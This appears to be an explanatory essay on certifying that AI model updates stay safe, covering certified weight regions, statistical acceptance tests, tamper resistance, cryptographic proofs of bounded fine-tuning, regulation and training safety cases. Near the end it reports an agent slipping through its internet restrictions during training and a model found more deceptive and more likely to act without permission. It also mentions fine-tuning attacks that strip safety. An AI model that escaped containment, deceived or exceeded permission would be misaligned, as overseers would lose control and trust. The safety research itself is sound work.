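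A defender could correctly reply that the constant only has to hold inside the ball, where the measurements were made, and the cap happens to match the largest distance that Scrivens sampled. But he describes the cap as a way to make the demonstration meaningful, not as the limit within which the constant is valid. And if the sensitivity does rise sharply just outside the ball, random samples from inside the ball are a poor basis for ruling out steep directions within it.

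Two other results are weaker than they seem. Scrivens reports that the ball accepts 35.2% of safe updates, but this is the share of the safe models he tested that were inside the ball (50 of 142). Testing more safe models outside the ball would have lowered it. He also argues that the Lipschitz bound is tight because the margin inside the ball never fell below 16.26. If the bound were tight, some model near the edge would have lost about 0.42 of the margin, but the largest observed loss was 0.05. The result mainly shows that random changes of this size hardly affect perplexity.

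Sampling has already failed in a similar setting. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for showing that GPT-2's next token stays the same under small changes to its input. The method tries 20 random changes, records how far the model's final feature vector moves, and multiplies that distance by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, a targeted search changed two predictions that the method had certified. The paper therefore uses a factor of 2, but the resulting bound is still an estimate.

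Scrivens's GPT-2 preprint also uses a formula to calculate radii of 0.00018 for GPT-2 and 0.00011 for a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. He says that these allow about three and two training steps, respectively. The radii appear to be too large. In his derivation, a change in one layer passes through all the later layers, and each of them multiplies the bound by another constant. The reported radii leave out the later layers' constants, since they equal 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by a constant for one layer. If each later layer could double a change, the limit for GPT-2's first layer would be 2,048 times smaller. The one-layer constant also leaves out the squared length of the normalised activations, which is about 768 in GPT-2 and appears earlier in the derivation.

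His claim that a finite constant exists is better supported, and he calls computing one at this scale the key open problem. Checking the proof by computer would not be enough to solve it. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) notes that machine-checking its own theorems does not establish that constants taken from a real model hold where people use that model.

### Chaining balls together

A small ball allows little learning, so Scrivens uses many in sequence, which he calls *chaining*:

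1. Test the current model and measure its safety margin.
2. Estimate L near that model and draw a ball around it.
3. Train, accepting any update inside the ball without another test.
4. When training reaches the edge, test the new model. If it passes, draw a new ball around it and continue.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and is safe while θ is below 10. Training starts at 2 and pushes θ upwards. The true sensitivity is 1, but the developer can prove only that L = 2 is valid. The first margin is 8, so the radius is 4 and θ can rise almost to 6. Testing again there gives a margin of 4, so the radius is 2 and θ can rise almost to 8. The balls keep shrinking as θ approaches 10, and θ never crosses 10.

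If every L is proved and every test measures the property exactly, chaining is δ-safe. Each model it returns lies in a ball of safe models, whatever data was used for training. Unlike with a region certified in advance, the developer has to keep the test and run it again for each new ball.

The robot controllers show the same shrinking. In one run with ten balls, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007, while the controller ended 0.120 from where it started. With a simulated two-jointed arm, the balls grew instead. That test defined "safe" as an average reward of at least −20, so raising the reward increased the margin by definition, though Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer.

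When Scrivens added obstacles for the arm to avoid, one of five runs accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks, even though he had multiplied his sensitivity estimates by 2.5 to be cautious. A proved sensitivity constant would have made these errors impossible, so they are direct evidence that an estimated one can fail even in a small system.

### The Qwen experiment

The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained LoRA adapters with about 1.26 million parameters for 200 steps and tested safety with 10 adversarial prompts. He then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack.

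| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Updates accepted without a test | 158 of 200 (79%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) |
| Tests run | 42 | 49 |
| Tests failed | 0 | 20 |
| Reduction in training loss | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Final model | Passed all prompts | Unsafe, with a score of 0.98 |

In the first run, training left the current ball 42 times, and each time the new model passed the test and became the centre of the next ball. Scrivens reports that the model travelled 234 times the ball's radius of 0.011. That comparison may be misleading, because he obtained the radius by adding up constants for all 28 layers, which suggests that each layer can move by 0.011. The adapters as a whole could then move about 5.3 (√28) times as far within one ball.

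Chaining saved a lot of testing, though it is unclear how much. Scrivens says the 42 tests took about 21 minutes, but he gives a total running time of 754 seconds, which is less than 13 minutes.

The first run is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 10 prompts had been a random sample of harmful requests, a model that passed them all could still fail on up to 37% of such requests, at 99% confidence. Scrivens acknowledges that this test checks only the mechanism. The stricter test then found 20 violations, so the first test was too easy.

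The radius also has a problem. Scrivens divides a margin of 1.0 by the estimated constant of 90.59. The margin appears to be the share of prompts that the model passes, since 49 out of 50 would give the final score of 0.98. But he counts that score as unsafe, so one failed prompt is enough to take a model from a perfect score to an unsafe one. The share also changes in jumps. A tiny weight change can turn a refusal into an answer if the two were almost equally likely, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound a jump. The margin for a ball has to be in something continuous, such as the gap between the scores of the refusal's next token and its closest rival.

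Scrivens takes the second run to confirm that the mechanism works with any safety test, because the share of updates accepted without a test hardly changed. That share depends on how far training moves the weights, so it would be similar even if the balls contained many unsafe models. The 20 failures don't directly refute the safety guarantee for models inside the balls, because they came from models that had already moved outside a ball.

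The final model failed the procedure's own safety test. This means that either a ball around a tested, safe model contained an unsafe one, or the program continued training from a model that had not passed the test. The preprint doesn't report which happened.

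## Can each update be tested instead of fixing a region in advance?

A developer can train without fixing a region and run an *acceptance test* on each proposed update, keeping the new model if it passes and going back to the old one otherwise. If the old model is safe and the test never passes an unsafe one, this procedure returns only models in the safe set, so it is δ-safe. It can also reach parts of the safe set that no certified box around the old model contains.

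The difficulty is building a test that never passes an unsafe model. Some proposals require a proof for every change. Others allow a small risk of error and aim to control how it builds up over many updates.

### A proof for every change

The strictest proposal is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, which Schmidhuber introduced in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function, such as expected total reward over its lifetime. One part of the program works on the task. Another part searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would give higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, and the machine makes the rewrite only after finding such a proof. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that waiting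 for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile.

If the axioms are true, the machine never rewrites itself in a way that lowers its expected utility. If it finds no proof, it keeps running its current code, possibly forever. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, either because the axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. For a neural network, the proof would have to cover the effects of the new weights on everything the system does later.

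Higher expected utility also doesn't guarantee safety. A rewrite that makes a disaster slightly more likely could still pass if it raises the expected reward enough, unless the utility function penalises the disaster heavily.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, require a proof of a narrower property. Their "model" consists of equations describing how something like a car moves, a control program, and a proof that the program keeps the car safe if the equations are right. A *verification-preserving model update* changes the model and supplies a new proof. If an update allowed for weaker brakes on a wet road, for example, the control program would have to brake earlier, and the new proof would have to show that it brakes early enough. A change without a valid proof doesn't count as such an update, so the old model and its proof stay in use.

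Designers prepare several such models in advance. At first the system takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and it drops any model that observations contradict. A car with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads would brake early until it had measured enough grip to rule out the wet one. The guarantee has no statistical error, but it depends on at least one model being accurate.

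Within those limits, a learning algorithm can choose any action, much as training can move freely inside an invariant region. The approach suits cars because a few equations describe their motion well, but nobody has comparable equations for the effects of a chatbot's answers.

### Accepting a small risk of error

Statistical tests check an update on a sample of examples instead of proving that it is safe. *Seldonian algorithms* are learning algorithms that limit the probability of returning a model that behaves in a way the user has ruled out. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) applies the idea to linear regression, where the predictions must not discriminate by more than a chosen amount. Strict Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, so the paper concentrates on *quasi-Seldonian* ones, which keep the probability only approximately below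 the limit. If the data can't show that any candidate is acceptable, a strict algorithm can stay within the limit only by returning no new model, so a developer updating a model would keep the old one.

The probability is over the random draw of the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover data that an attacker chose. A developer can fix this by training on whatever data arrive and then testing the finished candidate on a fresh sample from a trusted source. Suppose the candidate passes if its average score on N examples is at most δ − ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, an unsafe model passes with probability at most e^(−2Nε²), however it was produced. This guarantee is still slightly weaker than δ-safety, because an unlucky sample can let an unsafe model pass.

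*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test of whether a new version scores higher than the current one. In one form of the test, the program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the new version as it compares the two on a series of fresh examples. If it stakes a fifth of its money each time, it gains 20% when only the new version gets the example right and loses 20% when only the old version does. If the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. Reaching 100 units is therefore evidence of an improvement at the 1% level, and the program can stop testing as soon as that happens.

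The guarantee covers the whole run, so with a total risk of 5%, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that the system ever accepts an update that isn't an improvement. Each test uses up part of this 5%, even if the candidate fails. If nothing passes, the system keeps its current version, which satisfies the guarantee. The system must not be able to alter the test, the test data or the record of how much risk it has used.

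Wu and colleagues applied this to the weights of an image classifier. They trained a network on 100 classes of photographs, continued training it with several learning rates, and tested the most promising result on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. Only the new model was right on 3,941 draws, and only the old one was right on 954, so the update passed. For the next candidate, the counts were 401 and 405, so the program rejected it. On separate images, the accepted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added only 0.04 percentage points. The experiment shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts give little evidence about its error rate.

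In a larger simulation, which Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 times, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When it relied on a quick check of eight examples, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the full procedure, no runs did, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level, with no limit on the total risk, also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the full procedure.

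### Limiting the share of bad updates

Limiting the chance of accepting even one bad update can make a system reject almost every update. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Its method, TRUST, works on agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflow. The language model's weights never change, so the experiments test the acceptance rule but provide no evidence about fine-tuning.

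TRUST also uses a betting test, but the evidence it requires depends on earlier results. Suppose the limit on bad updates is 30%, split equally over 30 rounds. The first test then has an error level of 1%, so the money must reach 100 units. After four acceptances, the level rises to 5% and 20 units are enough, because one mistake would now be a smaller share of the accepted updates. A language model can give promising candidates a larger share of the 30%. It must set that share before the test, so bad guesses can make the agent miss improvements but don't break the guarantee. If a candidate fails, it is discarded and the agent keeps its current version.

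Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other rules on three benchmarks and two language models. The greedy rule accepts any candidate that scores higher on the validation sample. The betting test from *PACE* (2026) controls the error of each decision separately. The other two rules use Wu and colleagues' limit on total risk, with different statistical bounds. The averages below cover all six combinations of benchmark and model, with five runs of 30 rounds for each.

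| Acceptance rule | Gain in score (points) | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.11% | 8.4% |
| Total risk, Hoeffding bound | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Total risk, Bernstein bound | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST made far fewer mistakes than the greedy rule and gained slightly more on average, although the greedy rule gained more in two of the six combinations. PACE made fewer mistakes than TRUST but gained less. The mistakes were spread unevenly across runs. The reported averages and standard errors imply that half of the accepted updates in one TRUST run, and a third in another, were not improvements.

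In these experiments, TRUST's theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the score by ten points or more, which is a much weaker guarantee than 2.78% would be. An update that loses nine points doesn't count as bad, so a series of such updates could do serious damage without breaking the guarantee. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". Testing each candidate against the fixed threshold δ avoids this decline.

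### What repetition costs

Suppose a developer wants a total risk of at most 1% that any unsafe model passes during K updates. As with certificates for several regions, it is enough to give each test a risk of 0.01/K. With a safety margin of ε, Hoeffding's formula then requires

N = ln(K/0.01) / 2ε²

fresh examples per test. The table uses ε = 0.05.

| Updates | Risk per test | Examples per test | Fresh examples in total |
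|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 922 | 922 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,843 | 184,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 3,685 | 3.7 billion |

Testing 100 updates requires only about twice as many examples per test as testing one, and testing a million requires about four times as many. The main burden is the total number of examples, because every test needs new ones.

If the number of updates is unknown, the developer can give the kth test a risk of 0.01/(k(k + 1)). These risks add up to at most 1%, however long the process lasts. The hundredth test then needs about 2,800 examples and the millionth about 6,400.

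Small improvements take much more data to detect than large ones. According to a formula in Wu and colleagues, a single test at the 1% level needs about 2,700 examples to have a 90% chance of detecting a gain of ten percentage points, and about 270,000 for a gain of one point. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-improvement can go.

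PACE does not correct for repeated testing. The paper reports that a version with a correction across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement. But without a correction, if 100 bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. This may be acceptable if a mistake lowers performance by a few points that a later update can recover, but it is much less acceptable if one bad update makes a chatbot help with crimes.

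### Why a reused sample can mislead

Reusing one sample for every test would save most of those examples, but each result affects which model the developer trains next, so after the first test the candidate depends on the sample. Hoeffding's formula then no longer holds, just as it doesn't hold for a region certified on the data used to search for it.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin flips, so that no model has an expected accuracy above 50%. A trainer submits 100 models that guess at random and learns only whether each one got more than half of the questions right. The trainer reverses every answer of the models that did not, then combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined model scores about 60% on the 1,000 questions and 50% on new ones. Hoeffding's bound, corrected for 101 separate tests, would allow for only 6.8 points of luck, which is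 less than this gap of about 10 points.

A larger correction can make reuse valid. If the trainer learns nothing about the sample except whether each candidate passed, the results so far determine which model comes next, so a hundred tests can lead to at most about 2^100 different models. Allowing for all of them takes ln(2^100/0.01)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 14,800 examples. This is far fewer than 184,300, but every test has to use all 14,800, so the developer runs eight times as many evaluations overall. The guarantee fails if the trainer sees the exact scores, or if an attacker obtains the test prompts and trains a model to refuse exactly those.

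Wu and colleagues draw new random examples from the same pool for each test. This keeps the error rate correct for accuracy on that pool but, as they point out, not for accuracy on new images. If the 1,000 questions were the pool, the combined model would score 60% on it, so passing the model would be correct.

Gao and colleagues reuse a pool of validation examples for 30 rounds and assume that reuse makes a bad candidate look better by at most a chosen amount, which was two percentage points on each reused example in the main experiments. They have no method for finding the right amount from data. In one of the six combinations, the share of accepted updates that were not improvements rose from 10% to 23% when they removed the correction for reuse.

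### Must a test eventually stop working?

Scrivens argues that a whole class of tests is bound to fail if a system keeps updating itself. His *classifier gates* look at some features of a proposed model and decide whether to accept it. Let a_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and s_n the probability that it accepts it if it is safe. He sets two requirements:

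- The sum of all the a_n is finite, so the total risk is bounded.
- The sum of all the s_n is infinite, so the system never stops accepting safe updates. (These needn't be improvements, although he calls them that.)

By the theorem, no classifier gate can meet both requirements if the features of safe and unsafe proposals overlap and a_n falls at least as fast as c/n^p for some constant c and p greater than 1.

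A special case shows why. Suppose the gate receives one number for each proposal, and no value is more than 20 times as common among safe proposals as among unsafe ones. Then s_n is at most 20a_n, whichever values the gate accepts. If the a_n add up to 1, the s_n add up to at most 20.

The general proof allows the ratio to be unlimited as long as very high ratios are rare enough. Hölder's inequality then gives

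s_n ≤ C · a_n^κ,

where C is a constant and κ lies between 0 and 1. If a_n is 1/n² and κ is 2/3, for example, s_n is at most C/n^(4/3), and the sum of these terms is finite.

Scrivens also calculates limits for a finite number of updates. Suppose the feature follows a bell curve and safe proposals score on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. If the a_n may add up to 1, the s_n can add up to at most 9.2 over 100 updates and 87 over a million. With a ball that accepts half of all safe proposals, the s_n would add up to 500,000 over a million updates.

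### Does the theorem apply to real tests?

The overlap assumption requires that if safe proposals sometimes produce feature values in a given set, unsafe proposals sometimes do too. This cannot hold if the features are the weights themselves, because safe proposals sometimes land inside a ball of safe models and unsafe proposals never do. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a gate that takes all the weights as input.

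A ball check is itself a gate with one feature, the distance from the starting model. It accepts any proposal whose distance is below a limit. A classifier with access to that distance could apply the same rule and make no errors, so Scrivens's contrast between classification and verification depends on giving the classifier less information. The ball is useful because of the proof that a certain range of distances is safe.

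His experiments have the same problem. Scrivens tested 18 classifiers as gates for a small robot controller, and none met both requirements. Some of them saw all 240 weights, including a deep network that classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly but then accepted many unsafe controllers. The theorem can't explain those failures, because it doesn't cover gates that see the weights. More likely, 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary of the safe set. Any gate with a constant error rate above zero also fails the first requirement, because adding the same positive number forever gives an infinite total.

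The theorem also assumes that the overlap stays fixed or at least bounded. A test that uses more and more examples as the updates continue doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a larger sample separates safe models from unsafe ones more clearly. For example, the test with a risk of 0.01/(k(k + 1)) for the kth update has risks that add up to 1%, and a candidate whose true average score is at most δ − 2ε passes it with a probability of at least 99.5%. If at least some fixed share of the safe proposals are that good, the s_n add up to infinity and the test meets both requirements. The sample size has to grow, but slowly, from about 1,100 examples for the first update to 6,400 for the millionth.

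Scrivens could reply that this doesn't count as a gate, since he defines a gate as something that takes less work than a full safety check. The theorem would then apply to shortcuts that replace testing, and would not show that testing itself must fail.

Wu and colleagues prove a related result for statistical tests and state its scope more carefully. If the strength of the evidence in a single test has a fixed limit and the error levels have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances is finite. For tests with 512 yes-or-no observations, however, their upper limit on that number is 2^512 times the total error level, which is too large to be useful in practice. They add that the result may no longer apply to a system that increases the evidence per test.

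Scrivens himself lists several cases that his theorem doesn't cover:

- Some sequences of risks have a finite sum but fall more slowly than any 1/n^p with p above 1, such as 1/(n ln² n). The best classifier may then meet both requirements, though the number of safe updates it can accept still grows very slowly.
- Safe and unsafe proposals may be perfectly separable, perhaps because the developer allows only updates from a region that is already verified.
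- The weights may take only separate values, as in a quantised model. He replies that training usually computes updates at full precision before rounding.
- The system may be so far from any unsafe model that it needs no gate, or may make so few updates (100 or fewer, for example) that a classifier is good enough.

In reply to objections, he argues that combining several classifiers doesn't help, because the combination is another classifier with the same limit. A gate that learns as it goes can change the balance between a_n and s_n, but the trade-off remains. These replies hold if the features stay the same.

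Another objection is that a ball with an estimated Lipschitz constant is no more certain than a classifier with a very low error rate. Scrivens answers that a classifier's error is a mathematical necessity, whereas the constant is an engineering claim that better estimates can support. But until someone proves that the constant is valid, the ball's error rate is unknown, while a test on a fresh sample at least quantifies the risk.

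### Choosing between a region and a test

Once a region exists, checking an update against it takes less work than testing the update. The developer can do the check from the weights alone, without running the model or keeping old data. One certifying sample is enough for any number of updates, and it need not stay secret once the region is certified.

A region also works better when an update is bad, because projecting the model back into the region can keep part of what it learned. If an update fails a test, the developer must either discard all of it or try a model halfway between the old and the new, which takes another test.

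A test works with almost any model and any score the developer can compute, including a judge's rating of complete answers. The developer needs no access to the weights and no bounds on attention layers, so they can test a whole chat model, which regions cannot yet handle. Running 1,843 prompts for each of 100 updates is manageable.

Testing each update also lets training reach any point in the safe set, including points outside the certified box, such as (2, 1.9) for the two-parameter classifier. When a model gains a new ability, such as answering in Welsh, the developer can add Welsh prompts to the next test instead of computing a new region.

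If the safety score is an average over ordinary requests, neither testing each update nor fixing a region in advance detects a secret phrase that makes the model give harmful answers. But a proof about a region can cover every input in a stated set, while a test covers only the inputs it is run on.

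## Who must apply the procedure for the guarantee to hold?

Regions and acceptance tests both restrict what a training program returns, so they protect only the models that go through that program. Whoever runs the training has to apply the restriction, and everyone else has to trust them or find a way to check. Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

- *This procedure always returns a safe model.* This describes a δ-safe update mechanism. The claim doesn't cover any other procedure.
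- *These weights resist unsafe training by anyone.* Researchers call this tamper resistance, and it is a property of the weights.
- *Someone produced this modified model within agreed limits.* This concerns one finished update, whatever data and program went into it.

A safe update procedure doesn't make the weights tamper-resistant. A program can project every update of the two-parameter classifier onto the certified box around (2, 1), but anyone who has the weights file can change the parameters to (−1, −1), and the classifier will then reject (1, 0) and (0, 1).

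### Who controls the training

A developer that updates its own model controls the code as well as the data, so it can add the projection and rely on the proof, even when it trains on text from the open web. The remaining risk is a mistake in execution, such as a bug in the projection code, rounding the weights afterwards, or releasing a copy saved before the projection. Checking the released file against the limits of a certified box would catch all of these errors and takes only two comparisons per weight. Outsiders still have to trust the developer's claim that the released model meets the guarantee.

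A provider that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers fits the definition best, because the customer chooses the dataset while the provider keeps the weights and applies the projection. Projection onto a certified region would have stopped Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, if anyone had been able to compute one for a model that large.

One region can serve thousands of customers, but all of them share its flaws. If the safety score misses some kind of harmful answer, every customer can train the model to give such answers. The provider must also withhold the fine-tuned weights, because a customer who downloads them can train them again elsewhere.

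Someone who holds downloaded weights can leave out the projection, because it is a step in the training program and not part of the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that certified regions could support enforceable terms of use for downstream users. A licence could state such terms precisely by listing the permitted range of each weight. Enforcing them would require something else, such as an inspection or a cryptographic proof.

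### Weights that resist training

No weights can resist every modification, because whoever holds them can always replace them with the weights of an unsafe model of the same design. Tamper resistance can therefore only increase the data, computing power and skill someone needs to make the model unsafe. To guarantee a minimum for these, a developer would have to prove that no method requires less, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The evaluations so far measure resistance to particular attacks.

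Two papers give little reason to rely on tamper resistance that developers add after pretraining. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite studies in which heuristic defences failed against more sophisticated attackers, and they describe the start of an arms race. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It also describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker, and measures of success. Claims of resistance in different papers are therefore hard to compare.

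Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data looks more promising. A model trained to refuse may still have the knowledge it refuses to share, whereas a model that never saw the material has to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appear to resist more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier work had tested. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and batch sizes. It also concerns specialised biological knowledge, and filtering would help less with harms that need only ordinary skills, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email.

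### Proving that a change stayed within limits

If the weights can't be made to resist retraining, a regulator or hosting platform might still check how a holder changed them. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes a cryptographic way to do this without revealing the weights. The original developer publishes a *commitment* to the base model, a short code that ties the developer to those exact weights. The fine-tuner publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof that the change obeys a limit set by the verifier. The proof concerns only the difference between the two models, so the fine-tuner could still have used poisoned data or edited the weights by hand.

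Let Δ be the change in one weight matrix. The verifier can limit the rank of Δ, the number of weights changed, or the norm of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The rank check uses the fact that a matrix of rank r or less is a sum of r products, each of a column and a row. The fine-tuner encodes Δ as a polynomial, P(x, y) = Σ Δ_ij xⁱyʲ, and commits to polynomials f_k and g_k for the columns and rows. Only then does the fine-tuner learn a random point (x, y), at which

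P(x, y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + … + f_r(x)g_r(y)

must hold. If the rank of Δ is above r, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the chance of an accidental match is below 2⁻²⁴³.

The check on the number of changed weights works similarly. The fine-tuner commits to a list of changes, and a randomly weighted sum of the listed changes must equal the same sum for the actual changes. Even one unlisted change almost certainly makes the two sums differ.

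The norm check has a serious flaw. It gives every entry of Δ a random sign, adds them up, and repeats this m times. If R is the limit on the norm and β the accepted risk of error, every sum must lie between −τ and τ, where

τ = R√(2 ln(2m/β)).

With the paper's values of m = 40 and β = 0.005, τ is about 4.4R. The theorem implies that a change with norm above about 1.35R passes with probability at most 0.5%. But the proof uses a lemma that gives an upper bound on the probability of large sums, and it needs a lower bound.

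The conclusion is also wrong. If a change of norm 1.5R is spread evenly over many weights, each sum roughly follows a bell curve and exceeds 4.4R in about 0.3% of cases. All 40 sums therefore pass about 87% of the time. A change that moves a single weight by 4R always passes, because every sum is then 4R or −4R.

Shang and colleagues nevertheless report rejecting 498 of 500 changes of norm 1.5R. A lower threshold could explain this result, but it would also reject about one in six honest changes of norm 0.8R, the size used in their scaling tests. They report rejecting no honest changes, so either the honest changes were smaller or the program differs from the description.

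The table gives their results for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

| Limit | Proof size | Time to produce | Time to check | Violations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm, 40 sums | 67 KB | 19.2 s | 0.39 ms | 498 of 500 (1.5 times the limit) |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 28.6 s | 0.02 ms | 500 of 500 (rank 16) |
| 100 changed weights | 15 KB | 49.4 s | 0.10 ms | 500 of 500 (500 changed) |

A general-purpose proof of the norm limit takes only 192 bytes, but producing it for one such matrix takes about 11 hours.

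The only trained model in the evaluation was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which Shang and colleagues fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA. They limited the rank of the attention matrices to 8, the norm of the change in each feed-forward matrix to 3.0, and the number of changed weights in the token embedding to 200. The complete proof took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of weight changes. When they lowered the rank limit to 4, every attention matrix correctly failed.

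These times come from a prototype that simulates the polynomial commitments, so a real system could be slower. The norm check also requires the verifier to recreate the random signs, 671 million of them for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This is hardly possible in 0.39 milliseconds, so the reported time probably excludes this step.

Rounding could also make updates that follow the procedure fail the rank check. A LoRA update may have rank 8 when training ends, but adding it to the base weights and storing the result in 16 bits introduces a small rounding error in each entry. The difference between the stored weights before and after the update will then usually have a much higher rank.

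### When a limited change is a safe change

Even a perfect proof that an update stayed within a limit implies safety only if every model the limit permits is safe, so the permitted models must all lie inside an invariant region. Limiting how many parameters can change doesn't ensure this. In the two-parameter classifier, changing one parameter can turn (2, 1) into (−5, 1), which rejects the input (1, 0). Limiting the rank of the change doesn't help here either. If we write the parameters as a matrix with one row, every possible change has rank at most 1, so a rank limit of 1 would permit all of them.

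A limit on the norm of the update can preserve the safety property. The nearest unsafe point to (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of about 0.71, so a limit of 0.7 permits only safe classifiers. A limit of 1 also permits (1.4, 1.6), which is unsafe because it rejects (1, −1).

In a large network, limits on rank and sparsity do not restrict the size of the change, so a model can move arbitrarily far and still meet them. The Llama model that became unsafe in Guo and colleagues' LoRA training would pass a check set at its adapter's rank. Shang and colleagues point to a Lipschitz bound for a norm limit but do not calculate one for GPT-2, so nothing shows that their limit of 3.0 keeps it safe. They also say that their method constrains parameters, not behaviour.

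The most useful statement to prove would be that every weight lies inside a certified box. None of the three limits expresses this directly. Proving that the weights lie in a ball inside the box would be enough, but the ball's radius can't exceed the distance from the trained model to the nearest wall of the box. In a deep network, some early weights can barely move, so the ball would be tiny.

With such a proof, a hosting platform could refuse any model that had left the region. It would also have to check that the model it runs is the one the proof covers, because a dishonest fine-tuner could commit to a safe model and supply another. Whoever holds the weights could still run an unsafe model on private machines.

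### What regulators ask of planned changes

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem because manufacturers want to improve device software after approval. According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers must generally submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness.

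A predetermined change control plan lets them avoid this for changes that the agency has reviewed in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, their likely impact, and the methods for developing, validating and implementing them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application. It requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, not a mathematical proof.

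The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 43(4), as adopted in 2024, a system that has passed its conformity assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also describe the technical solutions that keep the system compliant, but this rule doesn't require a proof either.

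A certified region could still be useful evidence under both sets of rules. The limits on the weights would define which updates the manufacturer may make, and the certificate would give the minimum accuracy for all of them. But the manufacturer would have to explain what the updates are for and why accuracy on the chosen examples is a good measure of safety.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has proposed safety cases, a broader kind of evidence, for the most advanced AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea to training and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier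 reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The guidelines cover how developers train a model, contain it and monitor it. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) reports that they include reviewing training data, so that models aren't rewarded for cheating, and attacking the company's own sandboxes to find gaps. In the review process 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

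These measures could make an unsafe result less likely, but they don't limit which models training can return. In reinforcement learning, a model can also do damage while it is still training, a danger that these measures address but the definition of a δ-safe mechanism leaves out. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Without a certified region to project onto after every step, developers have to rely on containment and monitoring.

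OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles an acceptance test. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without the user's permission. The company hopes to train again from the same base model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

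Zvi doubts whether the September proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI implements it fully. Outsiders can't yet check whether it does. The proposal would give auditors enough access to verify a safety case, so the public would depend on what those auditors find and are free to report.
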